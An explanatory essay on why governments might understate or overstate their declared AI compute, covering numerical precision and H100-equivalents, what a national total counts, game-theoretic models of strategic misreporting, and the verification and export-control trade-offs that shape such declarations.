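# Incentives for states to understate or inflate their declared AI compute

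## What a compute declaration says and how it can mislead

A compute declaration is a government's statement of how much computing capacity for artificial intelligence it or its country holds. "Compute" here means the hardware used to train and run AI systems. A declaration may be public, such as a figure a minister announces at a press conference, or confidential, such as a note to another government. Either way, the government may gain by misreporting. Reporting less compute than the state holds is under-declaration, and reporting more is over-declaration. The same government can want to under-declare to a country that is deciding whether to sell it chips and over-declare to investors at home.

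Most of this compute sits in AI chips, processors that do mainly AI work, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of them. Governments treat compute as a rough gauge of national AI strength because a country with more of it can train larger models and run more copies of them at once. Compute is also the part of AI that outsiders can most easily count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives three reasons. The compute used to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, so their developers cannot do without it. Chips are physical objects in large buildings, which makes them easier to find than data or algorithms and easier to withhold from a buyer. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

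A full declaration would list the chips by model and number, their combined peak speed, their sites, their owners and the date of the count. Readers could recompute the speed from the chip list, inspectors could visit the sites, and naming the owners would help keep two countries from counting the same machines. An honest government might still hesitate to disclose the whole list because even basic facts such as location and capacity can reveal other strategically sensitive information, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out.

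### Who declares what in late 2026

In April 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the country's total "intelligent computing capacity", the official term for AI-oriented compute, at 1,882 EFLOPS, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*. One EFLOPS is a billion billion (10^18) arithmetic operations per second. The United States publishes no such total, since private companies own most of the hardware there and measure it by different standards. The available figures are estimates from outside the government. The Star cites work by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI and other policy analyses that gives the United States roughly 50 to 75 per cent of world capacity. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the compute of individual data centres from satellite images and building permits.

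The AI agreements that Washington and Beijing announced in the autumn of 2026 do not require either government to declare its compute to the other. In the main one, which dates from Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American version appears in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese version is the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages together. They nearly match, and neither mentions compute. Both set up a forum "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November in the American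 text and in November in the Chinese one.

The American and Chinese texts use different nouns. The American text uses "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless in a three-sentence passage about holding talks, but it would not be in a declaration, where the choice of noun determines which chips count.

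US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. The proposal left out export controls, the legal limits on selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to particular countries or buyers (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent planned for the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgment in command.

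Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described a further understanding that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. Neither account mentions a session of the AI dialogue or any exchange of compute figures. Udinmwen, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), noted that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

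A wider duty looks even further off. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an international reporting system that computer scientists are discussing, but it would place the duty on companies. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the firm renting out the chips would check that notice before granting access. No state would have to add up its own compute. So when China publishes a total, or the United States doesn't, the choice is voluntary, and each country can pick its own units.

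### Precision and the H100-equivalent

A figure in EFLOPS means little without its precision, the number of bits the computer uses for each number in a calculation. An FP64 number takes up 64 bits and carries about sixteen significant decimal digits, while an FP16 number takes up 16 bits and carries about three. Simulations of the weather or of a nuclear explosion generally need FP64, since rounding errors accumulate over millions of steps. Neural networks work with much lower precision. Circuits for lower-precision numbers are smaller, so a chip can hold more of them and do more operations per second.

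The H100 shows how much the choice of numerical precision can change a declared figure. Nvidia rates the chip at about 0.067 PFLOPS at FP64, 0.989 PFLOPS at FP16 and 1.979 PFLOPS at FP8 (one PFLOPS is a thousandth of an EFLOPS). Its rated speed is therefore about 15 times higher at FP16 than at FP64, and about 30 times higher at FP8. Nvidia also advertises FP16 and FP8 speeds twice as high as these, but they hold only when half the numbers in part of the calculation are zeros that the chip can skip.

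Analysts get around some of this by converting everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed at the same precision. The Chinese total counts operations at FP16, so the conversion is a single division:

1,882 EFLOPS = 1,882,000 PFLOPS
1,882,000 ÷ 0.989 ≈ 1,900,000 H100e

If the ministry was counting at FP8, its 1,882 EFLOPS would be only about 950,000 H100e. Epoch AI puts the largest American site by compute, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.11 million H100e, and the second largest, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 1.02 million. At FP16, China's declared national total is a little less than those two sites together, though the counts may be some months apart.

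The H100e is a far better unit than a bare EFLOPS figure, but it compares only peak speeds. Chips with equal peaks can differ a good deal in memory, in the links between them and in software, all of which affect how much useful work they do. The H100e figure also depends on the precision used for the comparison. A chip that matches the H100 at FP16 but has no FP8 mode counts as one H100e at FP16 and half of one at FP8.

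### The "6,000 times" headline

Coverage of the April figure shows how a declaration can mislead when there is no common unit. The Star, in an article from the South China Morning Post, reported that 1,882 EFLOPS was more than 6,000 times the computing power that China has on the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The article raised the possibility of a "dark pool" of Chinese compute.

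Running the division backwards, 1,882 divided by 6,000 leaves about 0.31 EFLOPS for all the Chinese machines on the list. That is plausible, given that the fastest of them comes in below 0.1 EFLOPS, against about 1.8 for El Capitan, the American machine at the top. But the Top500 ranks machines by their speed at FP64, and the Chinese total is at FP16. The article does warn that the two are not directly comparable, and it gives an adjusted Chinese total of roughly 120 to 230 EFLOPS, which amounts to dividing by something between 8 and 16. On that footing the ratio falls from 6,000 to somewhere between 380 and 730. (Even the adjusted total is a bit notional, since some AI chips have little or no FP64 circuitry.)

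The Top500's limited coverage probably explains most of the remaining gap. The list includes only machines whose owners run its benchmark and submit the result. Most companies with large AI data centres don't, and Chinese institutions have stopped submitting their most advanced systems. The list does not estimate national AI compute. The headline's method gives an equally strange result for the United States. Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.11 million H100e, does about 1,100 EFLOPS at FP16, or some 600 times the speed of El Capitan, yet nobody takes this as evidence of hidden compute.

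The newspaper made the comparison using a number the ministry had published, and there is no sign that the ministry meant to deceive anyone. Still, the episode suggests that a government could make its compute look much larger by quoting FP8 performance, or much smaller by quoting FP64, without changing its hardware.

### One fleet, several totals

Besides choosing a precision, whoever draws up the declaration must decide which chips to count. Suppose a hypothetical country has five groups of chips, all of them H100s for simplicity.

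| Group | Chips |
|---|---|
| Working at home, property of the country's own firms and agencies | 400,000 |
| Working at home, property of a foreign cloud company with customers elsewhere | 100,000 |
| In place at home but idle, for want of a grid connection or repairs | 150,000 |
| On order for new sites at home next year | 350,000 |
| Working abroad, on lease to the country's firms | 200,000 |

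The government can now choose among at least six totals.

| What the declaration counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Working chips at home that belong to national firms and agencies | 400,000 |
| All working chips at home | 500,000 |
| Working chips that national firms and agencies own or lease, anywhere | 600,000 |
| All installed chips at home | 650,000 |
| Installed and planned chips at home | 1,000,000 |
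| Installed and planned chips at home, plus chips on lease abroad | 1,200,000 |

Each total is accurate for what it counts, but the largest is three times the smallest. Varying the precision as well widens the range to nearly ninety times, from about 27 EFLOPS for the narrowest count at FP64 to about 2,400 EFLOPS for the broadest at FP8.

In practice, leased chips are hard to assign to one country. The five largest AI data centres by power in Epoch AI's list include one outside the United States, the 473-megawatt DayOne Nusajaya site in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. A site like that could appear in the declaration of the country where it is located, the country of its owner or the country of its tenant, or in none of them. The distinction already matters in law. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas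 data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, AsiaOne reported. A Chinese total that covered only Chinese territory would omit this rented capacity and so understate the compute available to Chinese developers.

Declaring electric power instead of chips doesn't remove the problem. The 96 data centres that Epoch AI covers have 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, or 19.6 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads, and their average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. There are therefore three defensible figures for the same buildings. Ranking sites by power also gives a different order from ranking them by H100e. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana ranks first by power, at 1,037 megawatts to Colossus 2's 946, but holds only 818,000 H100e to Colossus 2's 1.11 million.

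### Four ways to mislead, and honest error

Suppose the invented country has promised to declare every working AI chip on its territory. The right answer is 500,000.

The crudest way to mislead is to give a false number. If the government declares 300,000 chips when it has 500,000, anyone who could count the chips would catch it. An omission is harder to spot, because an inspector could visit every site on the list and find nothing wrong. For example, the government could give accurate figures for most of its sites but leave out a military data centre with 60,000 chips, and so declare 440,000.

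A government can mislead with a convenient definition without stating anything false. For example, it could define "national compute" as working chips that belong to national firms and agencies and declare 400,000, or include projects under way and declare a million. Unlike an omission, the definition is disclosed, so a careful reader knows what is missing, but the government is counting on most readers to see only the total. No definition is neutral, so choosing one is not in itself deceptive. Suspicion is more reasonable when a government changes its definition from one year to the next without restating the old figures, or gives different definitions to different audiences.

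A state can also make its declaration deliberately vague, so that readers have nothing specific to test. For example, it might declare "several hundred thousand advanced chips" or give a figure in EFLOPS without stating the numerical precision. If someone disputes the claim, officials can say they meant something else.

A government can use false numbers, omissions, convenient definitions or vague phrases to understate or overstate its compute, but the same remedy doesn't work for all four. Inspectors with enough access can expose false numbers and omissions. They can do very little about a convenient definition or a vague phrase, because their measurements won't contradict anything the government wrote. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is right that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification, but inspectors can only verify a claim that is specific enough to be proved false.

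Honest error can produce any of the same totals. Firms report to their government by different standards, chips fail, smuggled chips go unreported, and two agencies may both count a data centre they share. A ministry can also pass on in good faith a number that someone at a lower level made up. Even accurate counts go out of date quickly. The Star cites a projection by the market researcher International Data Corporation and the server maker Inspur that China's AI computing power would grow by 46 per cent a year between 2023 and 2028. At that rate, an accurate count that is twelve months old is nearly a third below the current figure.

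A false declaration is deceptive if officials knew it was false when they published it, but outsiders can seldom tell what officials knew. They can instead look for a pattern in the errors. Random mistakes should produce both overstatements and understatements over several declarations, and a government that made them innocently has less reason to resist correcting them. Errors that always favor the government's interests are more suspicious, but they are only weak evidence of deception, because a flawed method can bias the figures in one direction for years without anyone intending it. For example, a ministry that added new chips to its total each year but never removed those that had stopped working would overstate its compute every time, while believing its figures were correct.

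## Why states misreport their own strength

Governments misreport their strength because other governments act on what they believe about it. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which asks why two states sometimes fight when both would lose by it. In his example, two states dispute $100. A war would cost each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so each can expect $30 from fighting. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each of them more than $30.

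But if each side is sure it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. Rational governments with the same facts shouldn't disagree this badly. On Fearon's account, they disagree because each has private information about its own forces and intentions. Sharing that information seems the obvious remedy, so we need to explain why they don't.

Fearon argues that each government wants to avoid war but also to get a good deal. It may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win a concession. It may also hide its strength if disclosure would leave it more open to attack or spoil a first strike. The other side knows this and discounts its claims.

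In a simple model, state A decides how much of a disputed territory to seize after state B announces what it would fight for. B can announce anything without penalty. If a tough announcement made A seize less, B would make one whether or not it meant to fight. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and seizes the same amount either way. B can be more convincing with a signal that a weaker state wouldn't want to copy, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance. Words alone can also be credible if the two states deal with each other often enough for B to want a reputation for honesty, which is one reason to prefer yearly compute declarations to a single one.

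Even perfectly honest declarations would remove only some of the reasons for conflict. Fearon also describes wars between states that know each other's strength but can't trust each other to keep a bargain. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of his explanations to a race for superintelligence and puts more weight on the lack of trust.

### When cheap statements carry information

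Fearon's result is bleak because his state B always wants the same thing, the smallest possible seizure. Costless statements do better when speaker and listener partly agree. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied this case: Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows some number and a receiver who has to act on it. The sender would like the receiver to act as if the number were somewhat higher than it is, but not without limit. They proved that the sender will in effect report only which range the number falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof of one theorem, but the theorem itself is correct and they supplied a sound proof.)

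For example, suppose a country holds between 0 and 40 units of compute, where one unit is 100,000 H100e, and its ally considers every amount in that range equally likely. The government wants the ally to believe it holds 4 units more than it does, and dislikes missing that target in either direction. The ally won't believe an exact figure, because the government would always be tempted to inflate it. But the government can credibly say "below 12" or "above 12", which the ally takes to mean about 6 and about 26 units respectively.

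A government with exactly 12 units wants its ally to believe it has 16. The lower message would lead the ally to believe 6 and the higher one 26. Both are 10 away from 16, so the government doesn't care which it sends. A government with less than 12 units prefers the lower message and one with more prefers the higher, so neither has any reason to lie.

If the government wanted to add only 1 unit, it could credibly report one of four ranges, with boundaries at 4, 12 and 24. If it wanted to add 10 or more, the ally would learn nothing from what it said. Crawford and Sobel found that messages are generally more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

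A state may make a vague declaration without intending to mislead. A ministry that announces "several hundred thousand advanced chips", for example, may be giving the most precise answer that its listeners would believe.

### Looking strong and looking harmless

Whether a state overstates or understates its compute depends on what it wants the other side to do. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, distinguishes two situations in which the incentives to misrepresent run in opposite directions. In coercive bargaining, a state makes a claim and wants its rival to think it would fight hard for that claim. In reassurance, a state wants the other side to believe their goals are compatible, so that the other side doesn't take costly precautions against it.

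Yoder writes about goals and resolve, and applying the argument to hardware takes a further step, because a compute total isn't direct evidence of what a state wants. But a threat is more frightening from a state with more compute, and a state with very little looks less dangerous even if its goals are hostile. So states should generally gain from over-declaring their compute when they want to coerce others, and from under-declaring it when they want to reassure them.

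According to Yoder, reassurance makes sense only under three conditions. First, the listener must be unsure of the state's goals. Second, those goals can't be too far from the listener's own, because a state that wants a great deal does better to demand it at once than to spend years looking friendly. Third, the listener must be able to protect itself in ways that hurt the state, since otherwise the state loses nothing by alarming it and may as well look tough. With compute, a listener that controls the supply of chips clearly has that power, but one that sells nothing the state needs may not.

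Yoder argues that a rising state has especially strong reasons to look harmless, because it will be better able to get its way later if nobody stops it now. For the same reason, others can't infer much from its good behaviour while it is weak. Its threats, by contrast, become more believable as it grows, because it will be more willing to fight once it has more power. If Yoder is right, a country whose compute is growing quickly would reassure few of its rivals by declaring a modest total, even an accurate one.

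The same two states can be in both situations at once. In Yoder's example, the United States bargains with China over Taiwan while unsure whether China will uphold or challenge the wider international order. Even a bare threat needs some reassurance, because "stop or I'll shoot" works only on someone who believes that stopping will save them. A government that publishes a single compute total can't show a high figure to the rival it wants to deter and a low one to the supplier it wants to reassure, so it has to decide which of them matters more.

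### Hiding strength and showing it

A state that expects to fight has a further reason to look weak, because revealing its strengths could make winning harder. Fearon thought this motive might help cause wars, though he wrote that the theory had yet to be worked out. His example was Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win a war and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked immediately. Japan might have won concessions by correcting the Russians, but they had no reason to take its word, and revealing its plans would have made the war harder to win.

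*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) develops a theory of why a state might hide its strength, starting from the Korean War. In late November 1950, American commanders estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced over 440,000 UN troops. China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, using mountain roads and hiding them under camouflage by day. If China wanted to deter the American advance, hiding these soldiers worked against that aim, because the Americans might have stopped had they known about them.

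In Slantchev's model, one side makes a demand and the other accepts it or fights. A side that chooses to fight must also decide whether to mobilise extra forces, which is worthwhile only against a strong opponent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a strong challenger wins 80 per cent of the time against a rival that hasn't mobilised and 50 per cent against one that has, while a weak challenger wins 40 and 35 per cent. If mobilising costs the rival 15 per cent of the value of the prize, it will mobilise only if it thinks there is at least a 40 per cent chance that the challenger is strong.

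A strong challenger raises its chance of winning a war by 30 percentage points if it keeps its rival's suspicion below a certain level. It therefore sometimes makes the same modest demand that a weak challenger would make. If the rival accepts, the challenger gets a worse deal than it could have had, but if the rival refuses, the challenger still has the advantage of surprise. A state's failure to show strength is therefore poor evidence that it is weak.

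Scholars disagree about the Korean case. Some think China's threats were credible and Washington misjudged them. Others think Beijing wanted the war, which would be enough to explain its secrecy. Slantchev rejects both readings, but his model doesn't depend on the case.

Hidden compute would give this kind of advantage only if the rival could otherwise have responded in time, for example by building more data centres or cutting off supplies. The value of hiding it also depends on how long a lead in AI lasts. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026) argues that two rivals may both prefer to give each other warning if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If a large lead were decisive, the leader would have no reason to give warning, because doing so would weaken its advantage.

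A state can't impress anyone with a capability it hides. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) study how states handle this during long peacetime rivalries, when they can gain political advantage every year and may never fight a war. They find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they might be able to duplicate it, and when the rival probably couldn't counter it. The first condition presumably matters because a state with a substitute loses less if disclosure ruins the original.

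Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, reviews an article whose main case is American anti-submarine warfare during the Cold War. Holmes stresses how many audiences a government is trying to sway at such times, since allies and undecided countries tend to side with the likely winner. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of the Soviet and American navies. Soviet designers heaped missiles and antennae on the upper decks, where everyone could see them, while American designers put missiles inside the hull, so the American ships looked worse even though they were better.

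War on the Rocks describes the American unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft as a successful use of disclosure against the Soviet Union. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, finds that states in a crisis may reveal secret capabilities to substitute for military action, make brinkmanship less risky, or make up for weakness on the battlefield.

Holmes's main criticism of Green and Long is that a state can reveal what it can do and still conceal how it does it. This applies fairly well to compute, because a rival can't counter a national total the way it might jam or dodge a weapon, and it can't work out from the total which data centre does military work. A government that wants to impress can therefore publish the total and keep the rest secret, and it gives up less military advantage than it would by revealing a weapon's design.

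### A small model of misreporting

A toy model, meant only as an illustration, puts these motives together. A state holds C units of compute and declares D. Its payoff from misreporting is:

m(D − C) − pk(D − C)²

Here m is the reporting incentive, or what the state gains when others believe it holds one more unit. It is positive for a state that wants to look strong and negative for one that wants to look harmless or keep a surprise. The chance of detection is p, and k is the severity of the penalty. The penalty grows with the square of the lie's size, so a lie twice as large brings four times the penalty if someone catches it.

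The state keeps enlarging the lie until the next bit of it would cost as much as it gains. The gain per unit is always m, while the expected cost of going slightly further is 2pk(D − C). Setting the two equal gives the best misreport:

D − C = m / (2pk)

Suppose the state holds 20 units, or 2 million H100e, and k is 1.

| Aim | m | p | Best misreport | Declaration | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
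| Look harmless, weak checks | −2 | 0.25 | −4 | 16 | 4 |
| Look harmless, better checks | −2 | 0.5 | −2 | 18 | 2 |
| Look strong, good checks | +2 | 0.8 | +1.25 | 21.25 | 1.25 |

Whether a state under-declares or over-declares depends only on the sign of m. Better checks and harsher penalties shrink the misreport but can't change its direction. Doubling the chance of detection from 0.25 to 0.5 halves both the misreport and what the state gains by it. As p or k approaches zero, the best misreport grows without limit and the declaration becomes worthless, which is roughly Fearon's case of the costless announcement.

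One flaw in the model is that very small lies carry almost no penalty, so a state with any motive to misreport always does so a little. In practice, a proven lie of any size might cause a scandal. With an added fixed penalty of 20 for any proven lie, the state in the first row would face an expected loss of 5 for a gain of 4, so it would do better to tell the truth.

It also treats m as a single number, although m is a sum across all audiences. A state might lose 3 for each extra unit that a foreign supplier believes it has and gain 1 for each extra unit that investors believe it has, so m would be −2. If p were 0.25 and the state could report to each privately, it would tell the supplier 14 and the investors 22, but they could discover the discrepancy by comparing figures.

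### Correcting for the bias

A listener who knows m, p and k can undo the misreport. In the first row of the table, the listener hears 16, works out that a state in that position subtracts 4, and concludes that the true figure is 20.

The state keeps misreporting even though it fools nobody. If it declared the true figure of 20, the listener would still add 4 and believe 24, which at m = −2 would lower the state's payoff by 8. Declaring 16 leads the listener to believe the true figure, at an expected penalty of 4.

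Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) proves a much more general version of this. In Kartik's model, the sender wants to seem higher than it is but faces some deterrent to lying, such as audits with penalties or the work of falsifying the books. Almost every sender exaggerates, and the receiver allows for it. Kartik's example is stock analysts, whose recommendations run high when their firms do business with the companies they rate. As the deterrent grows stronger, the exaggeration shrinks towards nothing.

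Kartik also found that the receiver can't always correct for exaggeration. If there is a highest possible claim, senders near the top run out of room to exaggerate, so they bunch together at the highest claims and the receiver can't tell them apart. For a state that wants to look harmless, the limit is zero. The rule in the first row of the table is to subtract 4, which would give countries with 1, 2 or 3 units a negative amount to declare. They would bunch near zero instead, so a declaration of "almost none" would be harder to interpret than a declaration of 16.

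Correction fails more seriously when the listener doesn't know which way the state is leaning. Suppose that p is 0.25 and m could be either −2 or +2. A declaration of 20 could then come from a state that holds 24 and wants to look harmless, or from one that holds 16 and wants to look strong. The difference is 800,000 H100e, and averaging the two gives an estimate that is wrong by 4 units in both cases. (A listener this unsure would also react less to each declared unit, which would weaken the incentive to lie somewhat.)

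Not knowing the direction of the bias is a bigger problem than not knowing its size. A rival that knows the direction can treat the declared figure as a minimum if the state is under-declaring, or as a maximum if it is over-declaring. A rival that doesn't know the direction can't use the figure as either. The lasting harm therefore comes mostly from uncertainty about the state's motive, because a rival that guesses the motive wrong will correct the figure in the wrong direction and end up further from the truth than if it had believed the declaration.

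### What silence reveals

So far the listener has had to trust the state's claim or check it later. Suppose instead that a state can prove its total immediately, and that it may stay silent but can't lie. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began studying such cases in separate papers in 1981. Their best-known result, called unravelling, is that staying silent can reveal as much as disclosing the information.

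Suppose a country holds 10, 20, 30 or 40 units, all equally likely, and wants to look strong. If no country proved its total, listeners would guess the average, 25, so a country with 30 or 40 does better to prove its total. Listeners would then take silence to mean 10 or 20, an average of 15, so a country with 20 proves its total too. Only a country with 10 stays silent, and listeners correctly infer that it has 10.

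If countries want to look harmless, the same reasoning applies, but those with the lowest totals disclose first. Once the countries with 10 and 20 have proved their totals, listeners assume that a silent country has 35 on average, so the country with 30 proves its total too. Listeners then infer that any country still silent has 40. Refusing to publish would therefore suggest a small stock if a state is trying to intimidate its neighbours, but a large one if it is trying to calm them.

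Unravelling happens only if the state knows its own total and can prove it easily, and if listeners know that it can. These are strong conditions, and the United States probably doesn't meet them. Most of its hardware is privately owned, so the government may not have a reliable figure to prove. Its silence therefore isn't good evidence that its stock is large or small.

Kartik connects this result with the earlier ones by letting the sender freely make vague statements or say nothing. The receiver learns nothing if the sender can lie freely and their interests are far apart, but learns everything if lying is prohibitively difficult. Real declarations fall somewhere in between, and how honest they are depends on how hard it is to fake the evidence.

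### When proof is dangerous

Unravelling also fails when proving a claim would itself harm the state that makes it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring. Greater openness makes a rival more likely to catch it cheating, but can also improve the rival's prospects in a war. The rival can't trust the agreement below some minimum level of openness, and above some maximum it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, the two states can't make a deal. If openness carried no military risk, they could always make one, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman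 count voluntary reports as a form of openness, because a reader may infer more from a report than its writer intended.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed limits on large warships but not on armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so foreign governments could count battleships without inspections. Civilian aircraft and trained reservists were much harder to distinguish from military strength, and only inspectors could have told them apart. Britain resisted inspection partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If inspectors exposed the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty put it, France might stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Britain was relying on others to overestimate its strength, although it was never asked to declare a false figure.

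Coe and Vaynman use Cold War talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles to show how states can reduce the risk that inspections will expose their other weapons. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Both governments came to see the risk as mild and signed a treaty. Coe and Vaynman use the same trade-off between verification and secrecy to explain why Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors when it had no active programme left to hide.

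Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. There is good evidence of what officials feared, much of it from cabinet papers and memoirs, but it is less clear that this fear alone prevented agreement. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that the hawks prevail at home because the trade-off is severe, which is plausible but hard to test separately.

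If the trade-off were severe for compute, even a government with nothing to gain politically from a false figure might leave sites out. Mauricio Baker thinks it is manageable. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities to international inspectors, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. On this view, data centre locations are no more sensitive than secrets that states have already agreed to share.

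In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish between declaring who owns compute and declaring how it is used. A full declaration of use would cover the trained models and the algorithms behind them, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. A declaration of ownership covers only the data centres and is much less useful to a competitor. They concede that an enemy could use it to choose targets, but think deterrence and physical protection would reduce that risk.

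The nuclear precedent is encouraging but imperfect. A list of bases would not have exposed the superpowers' missile submarines at sea, whereas a country's largest data centres can't move. But outsiders have already located many of those data centres, so declaring them would reveal little. A declaration would reveal most about the sites outsiders hadn't found, which are the ones a government is most likely to omit.

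Daley is more worried than Baker and argues that even narrow compliance data could show how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and where its bottlenecks are, especially if a rival combines the data with satellite images, power use and hiring records. The rival could also store the data and analyse them later with better AI. Most of this applies to continuous records of how chips are used, which Baker and colleagues also regard as highly sensitive. A single national total would reveal far less. A yearly list of chips by model would fall in between, since it would show how fast the stock was growing and how much of it depended on foreign suppliers.

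So Baker's case is fairly strong for ownership totals and weaker for detailed inventories. But it considers only what attackers and competitors could do with the data. A state that expects to lose access to foreign chips if it declares a large stock has a negative m even if its data centres are perfectly safe.

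## Understating compute to avoid alarm and export controls

A state may under-declare its compute because it fears how others would react to a large stock. Rivals might build faster to keep up, or try to wreck its data centres. A government that controls the supply of chips might discover gaps in its export rules and tighten them. The fear of rivals and the fear of tighter export controls don't always lead a state to hide the same hardware.

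### Alarm and sabotage

A declared total alarms a rival only if it is higher than the rival expected. Suppose a rival assumes in its planning that a state holds 15 units of compute (one unit is again 100,000 H100e). If the state declares 20, the rival may approve data centres that it would otherwise have postponed. If the rival had assumed 25, the same declaration would reassure it. So a state that won't lie should keep quiet when its rivals underestimate its compute and publish when they overestimate it. If a state is willing to lie, it gains by understating its total in both cases, provided its rivals believe the figure.

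Supercomputing provides some evidence of this kind of alarm. Powerful Chinese and Japanese machines have regularly spurred the US Department of Energy and other agencies to push for more funding, according to World Trade Scanner's *China’s LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race*. James Lin, vice director of the supercomputing centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told a conference in Hamburg in June 2026 that a Chinese machine at the top of the rankings would be good for the Department of Energy, because the United States would panic and spend more. Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, thought Lin was almost certainly right. However, agencies that want bigger budgets have their own reasons to point to foreign machines.

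Sabotage is a more serious possibility. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that the great powers already deter each other from seeking sole control of advanced AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare it to nuclear deterrence. If one state sought dominance, its rivals would see a threat to their survival and try to stop it. They might begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and in the extreme bomb data centres.

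On this account, a state would want to appear to be below the point at which a rival would strike. In the toy model of the previous section, the reporting incentive m was the same for every unit. Here it would be close to zero over most of the range and strongly negative near the strike point. If a rival would attack at 30 units, a state with 20 gains little by declaring 15, but a state with 32 gains a great deal by declaring 29. The rival knows this too, so it should be suspicious of any figure slightly below 30.

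A national total is a rather crude warning sign, though, because the same 2 million H100e could train one enormous model or answer customers' questions. A rival that feared a bid for dominance would probably pay more attention to particular sites and what their developers were doing. So a government that feared sabotage would have more reason to leave one important data centre out of its declaration than to slightly understate the compute at every site, although the omission would help only if outsiders hadn't already found the data centre.

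### What a total tells the country that controls the chips

A country's declared total would help a government that restricts chip sales estimate how many chips evaded its controls. Suppose the government has records of legal sales amounting to 8 units of compute and estimates that the country's own factories have made another 5. If the country declares 13 units, the controls appear to be working, but if it declares 20, 7 units are unexplained. Part of the difference may come from old stock or a broad definition of what counts, but part may be smuggled chips or output from factories whose capacity the government underestimated. A list of chips by model would show where the difference came from.

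The controlling government can then act on what it learns. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Entity List of organisations to which companies can't sell American technology without a licence. China's National University of Defense Technology joined the list in 2015. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) records that the university had since bought goods under another name, using four addresses that weren't on the list. The bureau added the name and the addresses.

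Declaring a large amount of compute won't always lead to tighter export controls, because the response depends on where the chips came from. If they are foreign and the government imposing the controls never licensed them, it will probably suspect a leak and go after the resellers. If they are domestic, it could restrict the equipment and memory that the factories need, or it could decide that the controls are futile and only push the other country to manage without imports. A state under export controls should therefore want to hide the hardware it could still lose to sanctions and show the rest.

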